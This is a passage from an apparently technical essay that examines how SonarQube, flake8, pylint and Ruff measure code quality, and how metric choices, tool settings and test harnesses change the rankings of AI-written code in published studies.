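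A third assumption, that the time needed to fix code indicates its maintainability, matters most for whether the rating deserves its name. Letouzey gives every breach two costs. The remediation cost is the time needed to fix it, which he compares to the principal of a loan. The non-remediation cost is the extra work and other harm from leaving it alone, which he compares to interest. SonarQube's debt ratio includes only the principal. The ISO standard defines maintainability in terms of how efficiently people can change the code as it stands, which has more to do with the interest. The two can be very different. A misleading function name might take two minutes to fix but confuse every new reader for years, while a 3,000-line file that nobody opens might take days to split up but cause no extra work if left alone. SonarQube would assign far more debt to the file.

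The rating also depends on what counts as debt. In one of Letouzey's examples, making an application easy to change would take 12 days and 7 hours of work, including 8 days and 1 hour on reliability problems, because he thinks code must be reliable before it can be easy to change. SonarQube's maintainability rating leaves out findings that affect only reliability. Mallet reported more than 44,000 days of debt in 6 million lines of open-source code on Sonar's public server, 32% of it from missing tests. At eight hours a day, that is about 3.5 minutes a line, which would be a C on today's grid. Without the missing tests, which SonarQube now reports separately, it would be about 2.4 minutes a line and a B.

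Coq (2013), who worked at DNV, the company behind SQALE, said there was "not enough evidence" linking the method to software quality. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a mailing list discussion about system safety, he cited a study that linked a lower SQALE index to good industrial software, but wished more people would collect such evidence. He added that the method defines what good quality is. Code with no breaches is therefore good by definition, but whether experienced programmers would also find it easy to maintain has to be tested separately.

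### New code and quality gates

SonarQube calculates most measures both for all the code in a project and for new code, meaning code added or changed recently. A project can have an A overall while its latest changes get a B, because the small amount of new code has a higher density of debt. Colin made the same point in the forum case, that the drift towards A and B is weaker for new code, where the estimated writing time is smaller.

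Since version 2026.5, SonarQube has dated each new finding by the last change to its line, if the project's change history is available. When a team turns on a new rule, findings on old lines therefore count as old, and the rating for new code reflects only what programmers changed. Sonar's *Release notes* present this as a way to avoid blocking a change because of findings in code it did not touch.

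A quality gate is a set of conditions that code has to meet, such as a minimum letter rating or a maximum number of findings. A team can set up its project to block merging any change that fails. Sonar gives two descriptions of its default gate, also called Sonar way. For SonarQube Cloud, Sonar's *Understanding quality gates* lists an A for reliability, security and maintainability on new code, at least 80% test coverage of that code, and no more than 3% duplication. Sonar's guide to its defaults replaces the three ratings with a stricter condition, that a change introduces no findings.

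These conditions differ widely for maintainability. A 200-line change can have 300 minutes of debt and still be rated A, so it could add 60 five-minute findings and pass the first version of the gate, while the second version would reject it for a single finding. Sonar warns that conditions based on ratings "still allow some technical debt to sneak into your codebase". For security and reliability, the two conditions are almost the same, because a single finding above the informational level already lowers the rating below A.

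### Features for AI-written code

The current version of SonarQube Server is 2026.5, which Sonar (2026) released on 29 September. The previous version, from July, added a second built-in gate called Sonar way for agentic AI, meant for projects in which AI agents write or change the code. It replaced an earlier gate for AI-written code. Sonar's *Quality gate for agentic AI* lists six conditions, all on new code:

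- No reliability findings of low severity or above.
- No security findings of low severity or above.
- No maintainability findings of medium severity or above.
- No risks of low severity or above in the outside packages that the code depends on.
- Tests cover at least 80% of the code.
- Duplication is no more than 3%.

None of the gate's conditions uses the maintainability rating. The gate allows any number of low-severity maintainability findings but fails code with a single medium-severity one, whatever the debt ratio. According to Sonar, "agents rarely produce sloppy style" but introduce security gaps, reliability problems and risky packages more often than people do. If that is right, minor maintainability findings are a poor way to tell good agent-written code from bad, although they make up much of what evaluators count when they compare models.

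Whether code passes the gate can still depend on the mode. If the Docker rule is active, unsorted arguments pass the gate in Standard Experience, where they are a minor code smell. In Multi-Quality Rule mode they fail three of the six conditions, because they have medium severity for maintainability and low severity for reliability and security.

Projects can also display a badge called AI Code Assurance, which means that the organisation has applied a standard it considers appropriate. An administrator can mark any gate as suitable for AI-written code, including one the team designed itself. SonarQube makes no special checks on such gates, according to a reply from Sonar's staff in *Clarification Needed on AI Code Assurance in SonarQube*. SonarQube could also flag projects that seemed to contain AI-written code. It matched changes to programmers' use of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant,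 and did not examine the code for signs of AI authorship. Sonar deprecated that feature in version 2026.1.

Version 2026.5 added three paid products that work with language models. The Hunter Agent looks for security flaws that fixed rules miss, such as errors in who may access what, and reports them alongside SonarQube's ordinary findings, with the usual severities. If those findings count towards the security rating as others do, that rating will partly depend on which language model the customer has connected. The Remediation Agent fixes findings and, once SonarQube has checked the changes, proposes them to the team. Sonar Vortex analyses code while an outside agent such as Claude or Codex is still writing it, so that the agent can avoid introducing findings. In a project that uses the Remediation Agent or Sonar Vortex, SonarQube rates code that an AI has already revised to satisfy SonarQube's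 rules.

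## What flake8 counts, and how counts are adjusted for program length

Flake8 prints a list of findings and, on request, their total, but it doesn't compute a score or rating. Comparing programs or models with it requires turning that total into a metric, and the common metrics can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### The three checkers inside flake8

Flake8 has almost no rules of its own. According to Flake8's *Error / Violation Codes*, it comes with three other tools and merges their findings into one list. Pycodestyle checks layout against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, Pyflakes looks for likely mistakes, and Mccabe measures the cyclomatic complexity of each function. Each finding has a code that shows which tool produced it.

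| Codes | Source | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1–E5, E7 | pycodestyle | Indentation, spaces, blank lines, imports, line length, form of statements | E225: no spaces around an operator |
| E9 | pycodestyle, flake8 | Files that the tools cannot read or parse | E999: flake8 could not build a syntax tree |
| W | pycodestyle | Stray spaces, line breaks, outdated syntax | W291: a line ends in a space |
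| F | pyflakes | Unused, undefined or repeated names, faulty text formatting | F821: undefined name |
| C901 | mccabe | Functions above a complexity limit | C901: function is too complex |

This short file has findings from two of the tools:

```python
import os

def total(prices):
    count = len(prices)
    return sum(price)
```

Pyflakes reports that the program never uses `os` (F401) or `count` (F841), and that `price` is undefined (F821). Pycodestyle reports one blank line before the function where the style guide requires two (E302). Flake8's total is therefore four. Flake8 has no weights, so the undefined name, which will crash the function, adds as much to the total as the harmless missing blank line.

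pycodestyle's *Introduction* explains that the tool covers only part of the style guide, since simple algorithms cannot express some of its rules. Docstrings are outside its scope, and so are naming conventions, apart from rules against the easily misread names `l`, `O` and `I`. Flake8 therefore has no default rule for missing docstrings, which cost short programs so many points in pylint.

Flake8's mccabe plugin reports no complexity findings unless the user sets a limit with `--max-complexity`. PyPI's *McCabe checker, plugin for flake8* gives the example of a method with a complexity of 14 checked against a limit of 10. Each function over the limit produces one finding, so at that limit a function with a complexity of 11 adds as much to the total as one with a complexity of 40.

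### Defaults, noqa comments and plugins

Flake8 allows 79 characters per line by default and pylint allows 100, so a 90-character line breaks the rule in flake8 only. Flake8's *Full Listing of Options and Their Descriptions* also lists rules that are off by default, which pycodestyle's developers disabled because not all programmers accept them. One is E226, which requires spaces around arithmetic operators, so `width*height` passes while `total=price` does not. The list also includes W503, which forbids a line break before an operator such as `+`, and W504, which forbids one after it. With both rules on, splitting a long sum across two lines always produces a finding.

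The option `--ignore` replaces this default list instead of adding to it. Running flake8 with `--ignore E501` to skip line-length checks therefore turns W503, W504 and the other disputed rules back on, which may raise the total. The option `--extend-ignore` adds to the list and avoids this problem. In Flake8's *Selecting and Ignoring Violations*, a short example file gets one finding under the default settings and three with `--select E`, because that option also activates the E rules that are normally off.

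The comment `# noqa: E731` makes flake8 hide findings for one rule on one line. `# noqa` without a code hides every finding on the line, and `# flake8: noqa` hides every finding in the file. Flake8 ignores whatever follows `# noqa` if the colon is missing, so `# noqa E731` also hides everything on the line. Evaluators can run flake8 a second time with `--disable-noqa` to include the hidden findings. The difference between the two totals is the number of findings that comments suppressed.

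Plugins add further rules. For example, pep8-naming checks names, and flake8-bugbear reports the shared default list in the `add_item` function above, a problem pyflakes has no rule for. By default, Flake8 uses the rules of nearly every installed plugin, so the same version can give different totals on two computers. The Flake8 version does determine most of the built-in rules. Version 7.3.0 (2025), for example, uses pycodestyle 2.14 and pyflakes 3.4, according to its release notes.

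### The letter E in flake8 and in pylint

Both tools have a category E, for errors. In flake8, an E finding usually means that pycodestyle found a style violation, and occasionally that a file would not parse, whereas in pylint it means a probable bug. In the `total` example, flake8's only E finding is the missing blank line, and pylint's is the undefined name.

Confusing flake8's errors with pylint's can make harmless code look broken. In *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?*, Afrin, Xu and Mastropaolo (2025) tested whether a model writes worse code after quantization, which stores its parameters less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources. They ran flake8 and pylint on the same answers to 161 HumanEval problems. For DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B at its original precision, flake8 reported 330 errors and pylint reported none.

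The 330 errors flake8 reported for this small model must be almost entirely matters of style. Afrin and colleagues describe flake8's errors as violations of Python's syntax, such as missing colons, which would mean the model made two syntax errors per program. But pylint also reports syntax errors, in its category E, and it reported none, so the programs parsed.

The study also left out flake8's naming and complexity categories because every count in them was zero. Flake8 checks naming only if a plugin is installed and complexity only if a limit is set, so these zeros are weak evidence that the code was well named or simple.

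### Ruff

Many projects now run flake8's rules through Ruff, a faster linter from Astral. Ruff keeps flake8's codes, so an unused import is F401 in both. Astral calls Ruff a drop-in replacement for flake8 in Python 3 projects that use few plugins and format their code with Black, a program that rewrites a file's layout. Ruff includes all the F rules but only some of the E and W rules, many of which are redundant after Black has run. Code straight from a language model has usually not been through Black, so flake8 may report layout problems that Ruff does not.

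Ruff also includes its own versions of popular plugins such as flake8-bugbear, and has more than 900 rules in total, according to Astral's *Ruff*. Version 0.16.0, released on 23 July 2026, raised the number of rules on by default from 59 to 413. Astral's reason was that many of the added rules catch severe problems, including immediate crashes. Willison (2026), in *Ruff v0.16.0*, reported that the automatic checks on his Python projects had all started to fail because they installed the newest version of Ruff. Counts made with Ruff's default rules before version 0.16.0 are not comparable with later ones.

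The same version added a second kind of suppression comment, such as `# ruff: ignore[F401]`, which works in addition to `# noqa` and can go on the line above the finding (*pypi ruff 0.16.0*, 2026). An evaluator who counts suppressions by searching generated code for `noqa` will miss these comments.

Ruff is now downloaded far more often than flake8. Pepy.tech's *ruff* page lists 362.5 million downloads in 30 days, and its *flake8* page lists 54.0 million. Ecosyste.ms gives lower figures but a similar ratio, with 305.7 million a month on its *ruff* page and 39.3 million on its *flake8* page. Downloads are a poor measure of users, because a server that reinstalls its tools for every check downloads them again each time. Many more projects still depend on flake8, with ecosyste.ms listing about 153,000 code repositories for it and about 5,900 for Ruff, though flake8 has been available for 16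 years and Ruff for four.

Researchers also still use flake8 to study AI-written code, for example in *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (Afrin, Midolo and colleagues, July 2026), a study of prompts in five languages.

### Three metrics made from counts

Pylint's score has a division by statements built in. With flake8 or Ruff, and often with pylint's own findings, evaluators choose the division themselves. They mostly use one of these three metrics:

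```
findings per program = findings / programs
finding density      = 100 * findings / lines of source code
clean share          = programs with no findings / programs
```

Suppose that three models each write ten programs:

| Model | Lines per program | Findings | Findings per program | Finding density | Clean share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 in every program | 2.0 | 20 | 0% |
| B | 40 | 4 in every program | 4.0 | 10 | 0% |
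| C | 20 | 12 in each of four programs, none in the other six | 4.8 | 24 | 60% |

Model A has the fewest findings per program, and Model B has the fewest relative to program length. Model C has the largest share of programs with no findings, although it is worst on the other two metrics.

Counting flake8 findings per program favours short programs, whether they are short because they solve the task neatly or because they leave out part of it.

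The density of findings favours long programs, as pylint's score does. Adding comments does not lower it if the evaluator leaves comments and blank lines out of the line count, as is usual. With that count, a comment that runs past the length limit raises the density, because it adds a finding but no source line.

The clean share favours models whose faults are concentrated in a few programs, no matter how bad those programs are. It also depends heavily on the choice of rules. If a model never writes a description at the top of a file, default pylint reports at least one finding in every program, so the model's clean share is 0% however good the rest of its code is. Long programs are also less likely to be clean, for the same reason that they tend to get worse reliability ratings from SonarQube.

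None of these metrics distinguishes an undefined name from a missing blank line. An evaluator can do so by reporting each family of error codes separately, using the per-code counts that flake8 prints with its `--statistics` option.

### Findings per program and density on LiveCodeBench

Huang and colleagues calculated both findings per program and density, so their study shows how much the choice between them matters on real data. The programs answer problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks labelled easy, medium or hard. Each model had submitted ten answers per problem, and Huang and colleagues kept the first. They analysed 65,663 programs, about 15% fewer than the 77,015 possible with 73 models and up to 1,055 problems.

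They published detailed figures for ten models, the one with the highest pass rate from each of ten organisations. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures are more useful for studying the metrics than for choosing a model. Here are four of the ten, counting only programs that passed the tests:

| Model | Tasks | Source lines | Pylint findings per program | Pylint density | SonarQube maintainability findings per program | SonarQube density |
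|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | Easy | 11.36 | 5.19 | 45.68 | 0.63 | 5.55 |
| | Hard | 41.05 | 13.87 | 33.78 | 2.38 | 5.80 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Easy | 12.29 | 6.41 | 52.18 | 0.69 | 5.64 |
| | Hard | 35.90 | 9.71 | 27.04 | 2.12 | 5.91 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Easy | 9.91 | 5.70 | 57.56 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| | Hard | 27.28 | 12.36 | 45.31 | 0.85 | 3.13 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B (Nvidia) | Easy | 12.19 | 16.00 | 131.24 | 0.65 | 5.36 |
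| | Hard | 46.68 | 59.42 | 127.28 | 2.19 | 4.68 |

Qwen3-235B has 2.7 times as many pylint findings per program on hard tasks as on easy ones, but its programs are also 3.6 times as long, so the density of findings is about a quarter lower. Its code therefore looks worse on hard tasks when measured by findings per program and better when measured by density.

Density would fall with length even if the model's habits stayed the same, because some findings, such as pylint's for a missing file description, occur a fixed number of times. If a program has *a* findings of this kind and *b* more for every line, a program of *n* lines has a density of

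```
100 * (a / n + b)
```

which shrinks towards 100*b* as *n* grows. A straight line through o3's easy and hard averages gives about 4.7 fixed findings and 0.14 per line. It predicts 7.7 findings for o3's medium tasks, where the actual average was 7.45. The same method gives Qwen3-235B about 1.9 fixed findings and 0.29 per line, with a looser fit (9.3 predicted for medium tasks, 10.24 observed). On this reading, o3 has more findings than Qwen3-235B in programs of fewer than about 18 lines, and fewer in longer ones. The tasks differ as well as the lengths, so this is only a rough description.

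The two metrics can also rank models differently. On easy tasks, Claude Opus 4 has fewer pylint findings per program than o3 (5.70 against 6.41) but a higher density (57.56 against 52.18), because its programs are about 2.4 lines shorter. Findings per program seems the fairer measure here. Both models were solving the same kind of task and chose how long to make their programs, so density favors o3 for using more lines. Density makes more sense for comparing a small project with a large one, where length depends mostly on what the software has to do.

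On hard tasks, the ranking of o3 and Claude Opus 4 depends on the tool. o3 does better on both pylint metrics, while Claude Opus 4 does better on both SonarQube metrics, with 0.85 maintainability findings per program against 2.12 for o3.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by length does not adjust for differences in algorithm or programming style. They divide a group's total findings by its total lines, so longer programs count for more, as they do in a pooled pylint score.

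### A warning on almost every line

OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B is the outlier in the table. On hard tasks, its pylint density is 4.7 times o3's, but its SonarQube density is lower than o3's. Nearly all the excess in pylint findings comes from the warning category, which accounts for 94.52 of the model's 127.28 findings per 100 lines. Without warnings, the model would have 32.76 findings per 100 lines and o3 would have 26.20.

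Huang and colleagues do not say which message is responsible, but it seems to occur on all but two or three lines of a program, regardless of length. The model's correct programs for hard tasks average 44.12 warnings on 46.68 source lines, a difference of about 2.6. The difference is 2.3 on medium tasks and 2.0 on easy tasks.

Pylint's `bad-indentation` warning behaves this way. It fires on each line whose indentation is not a multiple of four spaces, and it cannot fire on lines with no indentation, such as the first line of a function. For example, a model that indented by two spaces would get a warning on most of its lines. This is an inference from averages, but anyone could check it by running pylint on the model's public LiveCodeBench submissions.

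Huang and colleagues treat pylint's warnings and errors as signs of poor reliability, so if indentation is the cause, the metric would also mislead by making the model look unreliable because of its spacing. Flake8 would report much of the same indentation as a layout problem (E111), which an automatic formatter would quickly fix.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google, also has many warnings on easy tasks, at 20.99 per 100 lines against o3's 0.59. But its correct programs average roughly two warnings each at every level of difficulty (2.65, 1.69 and 1.85), so the density drops to 4.77 on hard tasks. Most of its warnings seem to come from something it does once or twice per program. A list of the most frequent messages would make the category totals for both models much easier to interpret.

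### Why failed programs need separate treatment

The table above leaves out programs that failed their tests. Failed programs can be unfinished, which leaves fewer lines for a linter to flag. Including them can make a model's code look cleaner because the model fails more often.

Counting only correct programs reverses the order of two models on hard tasks. Over all programs, Mistral-Large averages 7.96 pylint findings per program and o3 averages 9.55. Among correct programs, Mistral-Large averages 10.23 and o3 averages 9.71. Mistral-Large's correct programs average 32 source lines, but all its programs together average only 26, so its incorrect programs must be much shorter than its correct ones.

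Failed programs can also be longer than correct ones, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 46 lines and 18.22 findings over all its hard-task programs, against 39 lines and 15.96 findings for the correct ones. Including failures therefore makes Mistral-Large look better and Gemini 2.5 Pro look worse, and the gap between them grows from 5.7 to 10.3 findings per program. Because the effect can go either way, an evaluator cannot correct for it without knowing which programs failed.

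Dividing by length removes part of the problem. O3 has a lower pylint density than Mistral-Large on hard tasks whether or not the failures are included. But density cannot account for code missing from a failed program, which may be the difficult part.

Huang and colleagues point out that keeping only correct programs leaves few from a model with a low pass rate, which makes its averages less stable. Dropping incorrect programs, like dropping programs that do not parse, can also favour a model that solved mainly the easier problems. Comparing two models only on problems that both solved makes the sample even smaller.

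The relationship between correctness and pylint findings also depends on the benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, models with higher pass rates tended to write longer and more complex code, with more convention and refactor findings per program. Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 29 of the models on HumanEval, which has simpler problems, and found that models with higher pass rates tended to have fewer pylint findings per program.

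## One generated function under all three tools

A language model asked for the even numbers in a list might write this file:

```python
import os

def evens(values):
    result = []
    for i in range(len(values)):
        if values[i] % 2 == 0:
            result.append(values[i])
    return result
```

The function works. For example, `evens([1, 2, 4])` returns `[2, 4]`. The findings below come from the tools' documented default rules, not from running them. They assume that the file is named `evens.py` and ends with a newline.

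### Findings before and after repair

Pylint has four findings for this file:

- The file has no description at the top (convention).
- The function has no docstring (convention).
- The program imports `os` and never uses it (warning).
- The loop counts through positions with `range(len(values))` and then looks up each item (convention).

The second finding applies even though the function is short. Pylint has an option to exempt short functions, but it is off by default, so only functions whose names start with an underscore are exempt. Pylint does not flag the name of the loop variable `i` because it is on a list of names that pylint always accepts.

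The file has seven statements: the import, the function definition, the assignment, the `for`, the `if`, the call to `append` and the `return`. The score is therefore 10 − 10 × 4/7 = 4.29.

Flake8 reports two problems, the unused import (F401) and the single blank line before the function where the style guide requires two (E302). The unused import is the only problem that pylint also reports. Flake8 has no default rule for docstrings or for this kind of loop, and pylint does not check blank lines.

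A programmer could repair the file in three steps:

| Version | Statements | Pylint findings | Pylint score | Flake8 findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 4 | 4.29 | 2 |
| Import removed | 6 | 3 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Both docstrings added | 6 | 1 | 8.33 | 0 |
| Loop goes directly over the values | 6 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

Removing the import clears both flake8 findings, because the function then starts the file and needs no blank lines before it. Flake8 has nothing more to report at that point, while pylint is still at 5.00. The final version looks like this:

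```python
"""Select numbers from a list."""

def evens(values):
    """Return the even numbers in values."""
    result = []
    for value in values:
        if value % 2 == 0:
            result.append(value)
    return result
```

The two docstrings raise the pylint score the most, by 3.33 points. Pylint checks only that docstrings exist and contain some text, so a single letter `x` in each would have raised the score by the same amount.

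The last step departs slightly from pylint's advice. Pylint's *consider-using-enumerate / C0200* recommends `enumerate`, a built-in function that supplies each position together with its item, but `evens` doesn't need the position. Someone who followed the advice literally would leave `i` unused and get a warning for that instead, and the score would stay at 8.33.

Changing `== 0` to `== 1` in the final version makes the function return the odd numbers, so its docstring becomes false. Pylint still gives 10.00 and flake8 reports nothing, because no rule checks the condition against the function's name or description. The same change to the original file would leave its Pylint score at 4.29.

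### The same function in SonarQube

SonarQube's result depends on the rules in the quality profile and the repair time of each. The original file has seven lines of code and an estimated writing time of 210 minutes, so it keeps an A for maintainability if its debt is at most 10.5 minutes.

Few of pylint's messages are likely to count in SonarQube. SonarQube has a rule against unused imports, but in an April 2025 copy of the rule's specification, *Unnecessary imports should be removed*, SonarSource lists Python among the languages the rule is meant for, not among those it covers. A developer who worked on the rule commented in 2013 that an unused import "does not harm, but it should be avoided". The function's cognitive complexity is 3 (one point for the loop and two for the condition inside it), well below the default limit of 15. The function is therefore likely to get an A.

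The function would still get an A if a team's profile had a five-minute rule for the loop and another for the missing function docstring, since the debt would be 10 minutes and the ratio 4.8%. A third five-minute finding would raise the ratio to 7.1%, a B.

With just those two findings, deleting the unused import would make the rating worse, because that line adds 30 minutes to the estimated writing time. Without it, the file would have six lines and an estimated writing time of 180 minutes, and the same 10 minutes of debt would be 5.6% of that time, a B.

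### The tools side by side

| | Pylint | Flake8 | SonarQube |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Layout, naming, docstrings, likely mistakes, structure | Layout and likely mistakes; complexity if the user sets a limit | Reliability, security and maintainability |
| Scale | Score of up to 10 | Number of findings | Letter from A to E for each quality |
| Divisor | Statements | None | Lines of code × 30 minutes, for maintainability only |
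| Default strictness | High: docstrings everywhere, lines of at most 100 characters | Moderate: lines of at most 79 characters, disputed layout rules off | Low on style: the rules that Sonar considers most important |
| Languages | Python | Python | Many, including Python and Java |
| Code that does not parse | One error and no score | One finding, E999 | A finding, if the profile includes the rule for parsing errors |
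| `evens` as first written | 4.29 | 2 | Probably A |

If the model had forgotten the colon after `def evens(values)`, current versions of flake8 would report the syntax error and skip the other checks. The total would fall from two findings to one, so a program that cannot run would look better than one that works.

### Settings, versions and missing packages

Evaluators who use pylint choose its rules, either deliberately or by accepting the defaults. For the original `evens`, turning off the docstring rules gives a score of 7.14, keeping only warnings and errors gives 8.57, and keeping only errors gives 10.00. Renaming the function to `_evens` exempts it from the docstring rule and raises its score under the default rules to 5.71.

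Some researchers choose the rules to suit AI-written code. In *ReCatcher*, Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) compared successive versions of code-writing models to see whether an update made their output worse. They started from their earlier list of faults in such code, ran pylint on labelled examples of each fault, and kept the messages that matched. The maintainability category has four faults: duplicated code, duplicated comments, an unnecessary `else` and an unnecessary conditional block. `evens` contains none of them, so ReCatcher would report no maintainability faults in it, although pylint rates it at 4.29.

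Abbassi and colleagues also had to supplement pylint. They wrote their own rule for conditions that only return `True` or `False`, and used PMD's copy-paste detector to find repetition within a single answer, which pylint's duplicate-code rule misses.

The Pylint version can also change the score, though not for `evens` as written. If the model had called the list `xs` and the result `r`, Pylint 3.0 and later would still give 4.29, but earlier versions would add two findings for short names and give 1.43. Pylint's *invalid-name / C0103* explains how to restore the old behaviour by banning names of one or two characters.

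Even the seemingly simple rule for unused imports has more than one version. In an example from Astral's *unused-import (F401)*, a file imports `a` and then `a.b` and uses neither. Ruff's stable mode reports only the second import, while its preview mode reports both. Sonar also cut SonarQube's repair estimate for one Python rule from two minutes to one, which halves the debt from each finding of that rule even though the code is unchanged.

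Python version settings have a similar effect. By default, SonarQube treats Python code as compatible with both Python 2 and Python 3, and SonarSource warns that this setting silences some findings to avoid false alarms. Pylint defaults to the version of Python it runs on, so the same release of pylint can apply different rules on computers with different Python versions.

The largest environmental effect comes from packages that the evaluator has not installed. Pylint looks up each imported package and reports an error, with a weight of 5, for any it cannot find. If the repaired function used the numerical library numpy, with one extra statement to import it, the file would score 10.00 on a computer with numpy and 2.86 on one without it. Flake8 does not look packages up, so its total would be zero on both.

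This import error occurs because the package is not installed on the evaluator's computer, not because the code is wrong. It is easy to confuse with a real fault, where the model uses a package without importing it. Pylint reports that fault as an undefined variable, also with a weight of 5. Evaluators who run pylint on code with many outside packages can install the packages first or turn off the import-error rule, and should report which they did.

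### How a test harness saves the code

A test harness is the program that collects a model's answers, saves them and runs the tests. Its author decides what to call the files, whether to keep the prompt, and whether to add a newline at the end. None of these decisions affects the tests, but all of them can affect pylint's score. Here is the original function again, with the model's code unchanged in every row except the last:

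| How the harness handles the answer | Weighted findings / statements | Pylint score |
|---|---|---|
| Saves it as `evens.py` | 4 / 7 | 4.29 |
| Saves it without a final newline | 5 / 7 | 2.86 |
| Saves it as `Task12.py` | 5 / 7 | 2.86 |
| Saves it as `Task12.py` without a final newline | 6 / 7 | 1.43 |
| Saves it as `__init__.py` in its own folder | 3 / 7 | 5.71 |
| Keeps a docstring that came with the prompt | 3 / 7 | 5.71 |
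| Asks the model to put the function in a class | 6 / 8 | 2.50 |

Pylint takes a module's name from its file, so `Task12.py` breaks the rule that names should be in lower case. Pylint's *unused-import / W0611* explains the higher score with `__init__.py`. Files with that name often import things for other files to use, so pylint does not check them for unused imports. The class lowers the score because pylint expects it to have a docstring and at least two public methods.

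The missing final newline is the easiest of these effects to overlook. Models usually return code inside a marked block, and a harness that extracts the block and trims its ends removes the final newline from every answer. Flake8 also reports this, so its total for `evens` would rise from two to three.

Something like this may have happened when Afrin and colleagues studied prompts in five languages. They print two answers to one task. The answer to the Italian prompt has eight pylint convention findings, and the answer to the English prompt has five. Both lists include a missing final newline, a missing file description and an invalid name. The missing newlines are more likely to come from how the researchers extracted the code than from how the model writes. The invalid name could come from the file's name or from the function signature, which was the same in both prompts.

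Besides the three findings that both answers share, the Italian answer has five and the English answer has two. The five are four long lines and a stray space. The English answer lacks a function docstring and has an import in the wrong place, which Afrin and colleagues consider the greater threat to maintainability. Pylint's score weights all of these findings equally.

The wording of the request matters in the same way. Afrin and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek for self-contained code, but asked Claude to put the method in a class, because the first wording did not reliably produce a class. This difference would bias a ranking of the three models by pylint score wherever the class request applied, but it does not bias a comparison of Italian and English prompts for the same model.

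### Precision and overlap on human-written Java

Even if the three tools give different results for `evens`, they may give similar results on average over a large body of code. In the most detailed comparison, *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools*, Lenarduzzi, Lujan and colleagues (2021) ran SonarQube and five other analysers on 47 open-source Java projects. Checkstyle, which mainly checks layout and coding conventions, reported 9.7 million findings, about two thirds of them for indentation or tab characters. On the same code, SonarQube reported 418,433, and Coverity Scan, which looks for defects, reported 7,431.

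Lenarduzzi and colleagues put the overlap between tools at about 0.4%, which probably understates it. They divided 17,977 overlaps by 4.43 million possible ones, but they describe the overlaps as pairs of rules, while the divisor is a number of findings. The counts are consistent with pairs of rules. The projects broke 8 of Better Code Hub's rules and 180 of SonarQube's, which allows at most 1,440 pairs, and the study lists 517. If one pair of rules can coincide thousands of times and count once, 0.4% is not the share of findings on which two tools agree.

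A separate check better supports their conclusion. For the pairs of rules that coincided most often, they counted how often both rules fired in the same class, and agreement was low for every pair. One would also expect low agreement from tools that check for different things, as pylint and flake8 do on `evens`.

To measure precision, the share of findings that are correct, two of the researchers independently judged between 367 and 384 findings from each tool and then settled their disagreements. Here are the results:

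| Tool | Findings judged | Judged correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkstyle | 384 | 330 | 86% |
| FindBugs | 379 | 217 | 57% |
| PMD | 384 | 199 | 52% |
| Coverity Scan | 367 | 136 | 37% |
| Better Code Hub | 375 | 109 | 29% |
| SonarQube | 384 | 69 | 18% |

If four out of five SonarQube findings are false alarms, the total of their repair times is mostly unnecessary work. But the false-alarm rate depends on what the judges meant by a correct finding. They accepted Checkstyle's findings because a wrongly indented line is a plain fact, though they added that such findings have little effect on how the code works. They rejected PMD findings about the names of abstract classes where a project's own guidelines prescribed other names, even though the code broke PMD's rule.

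SonarQube's most frequent findings in these projects included commented-out code and several statements on one line. Tools rarely misidentify these, so a precision of 18% suggests that the judges often rejected findings that were accurate but not worth acting on. If so, the figure reflects the importance of SonarQube's rules more than its accuracy in applying them. Checkstyle's 86% would then rest on a more lenient standard, and the two numbers would not be comparable.

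The figure also comes from an old version, SonarQube 6.7.7, with the default settings of the time. Sonar has since changed its default rules repeatedly, partly to reduce false alarms, and its Python rules are different from its Java rules. Later papers tend to omit these details. For example, *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) used SonarQube 10.0 but cites the precision of 0.18 without giving the version it came from. The precision figure is reasonable evidence that SonarQube can raise many findings that programmers would dismiss, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens with AI-written Python today.

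### Agreement on AI-written Python

Two studies ran pylint, flake8 and SonarCloud, the former name of SonarQube's hosted version, on the same generated code. In their study of quantization, Afrin and colleagues compared six models at full precision with compressed versions of the same models, on 161 Python problems from HumanEval and 42 from another benchmark, McEval. The tools diverge most clearly on the largest DeepSeek model:

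| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | SonarCloud maintainability findings | Pylint findings | Flake8 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, full precision | 17 | 473 | 456 |
| HumanEval, compressed | 29 | 458 | 441 |
| McEval, full precision | 23 | 429 | 632 |
| McEval, compressed | 29 | 424 | 613 |

On both benchmarks, compression makes the code look worse in SonarCloud and slightly better in pylint and flake8. Pylint's results also differ by category. On McEval, the compressed model's code has 23 fewer convention findings but 3 more errors, 11 more warnings and 4 more refactoring findings. The total falls from 429 to 424 when all findings count equally, but rises to 436 when errors are weighted by five, as in pylint's score.

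The totals from the three tools move in the same direction in six of the twelve comparisons. If the totals moved at random, this would happen in about three. Pylint and flake8 agree with each other most often, in nine of the twelve. Afrin and colleagues conclude that the SonarCloud trends largely hold for the two linters.

Most of these changes are small, however, and could be random variation. Afrin and colleagues tested each measure and, for Python, found a significant difference only in pylint's warnings, with an effect that was small at most. Even SonarCloud's increase from 17 to 29 was not significant. When two models score this closely, tools may disagree about which is better because there is no difference to detect.

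On HumanEval, pylint reports between 386 and 414 convention findings for each of the twelve model versions, or about 2.5 per program, while the pass rate ranges from 27% to 69% and SonarCloud's maintainability findings range from 17 to 47. Most of the convention findings probably come from something common to nearly every program, such as a missing file description or the way the harness saved the files. They make up most of pylint's total, so they can hide differences between models in the other categories.

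Afrin and colleagues also rated 100 programs by hand for consistency and readability. These ratings cannot settle which tool was right, because the programs all came from the compressed version of CodeLlama-34B. They offer no comparison with full precision and do not cover the DeepSeek model on which the tools disagreed.

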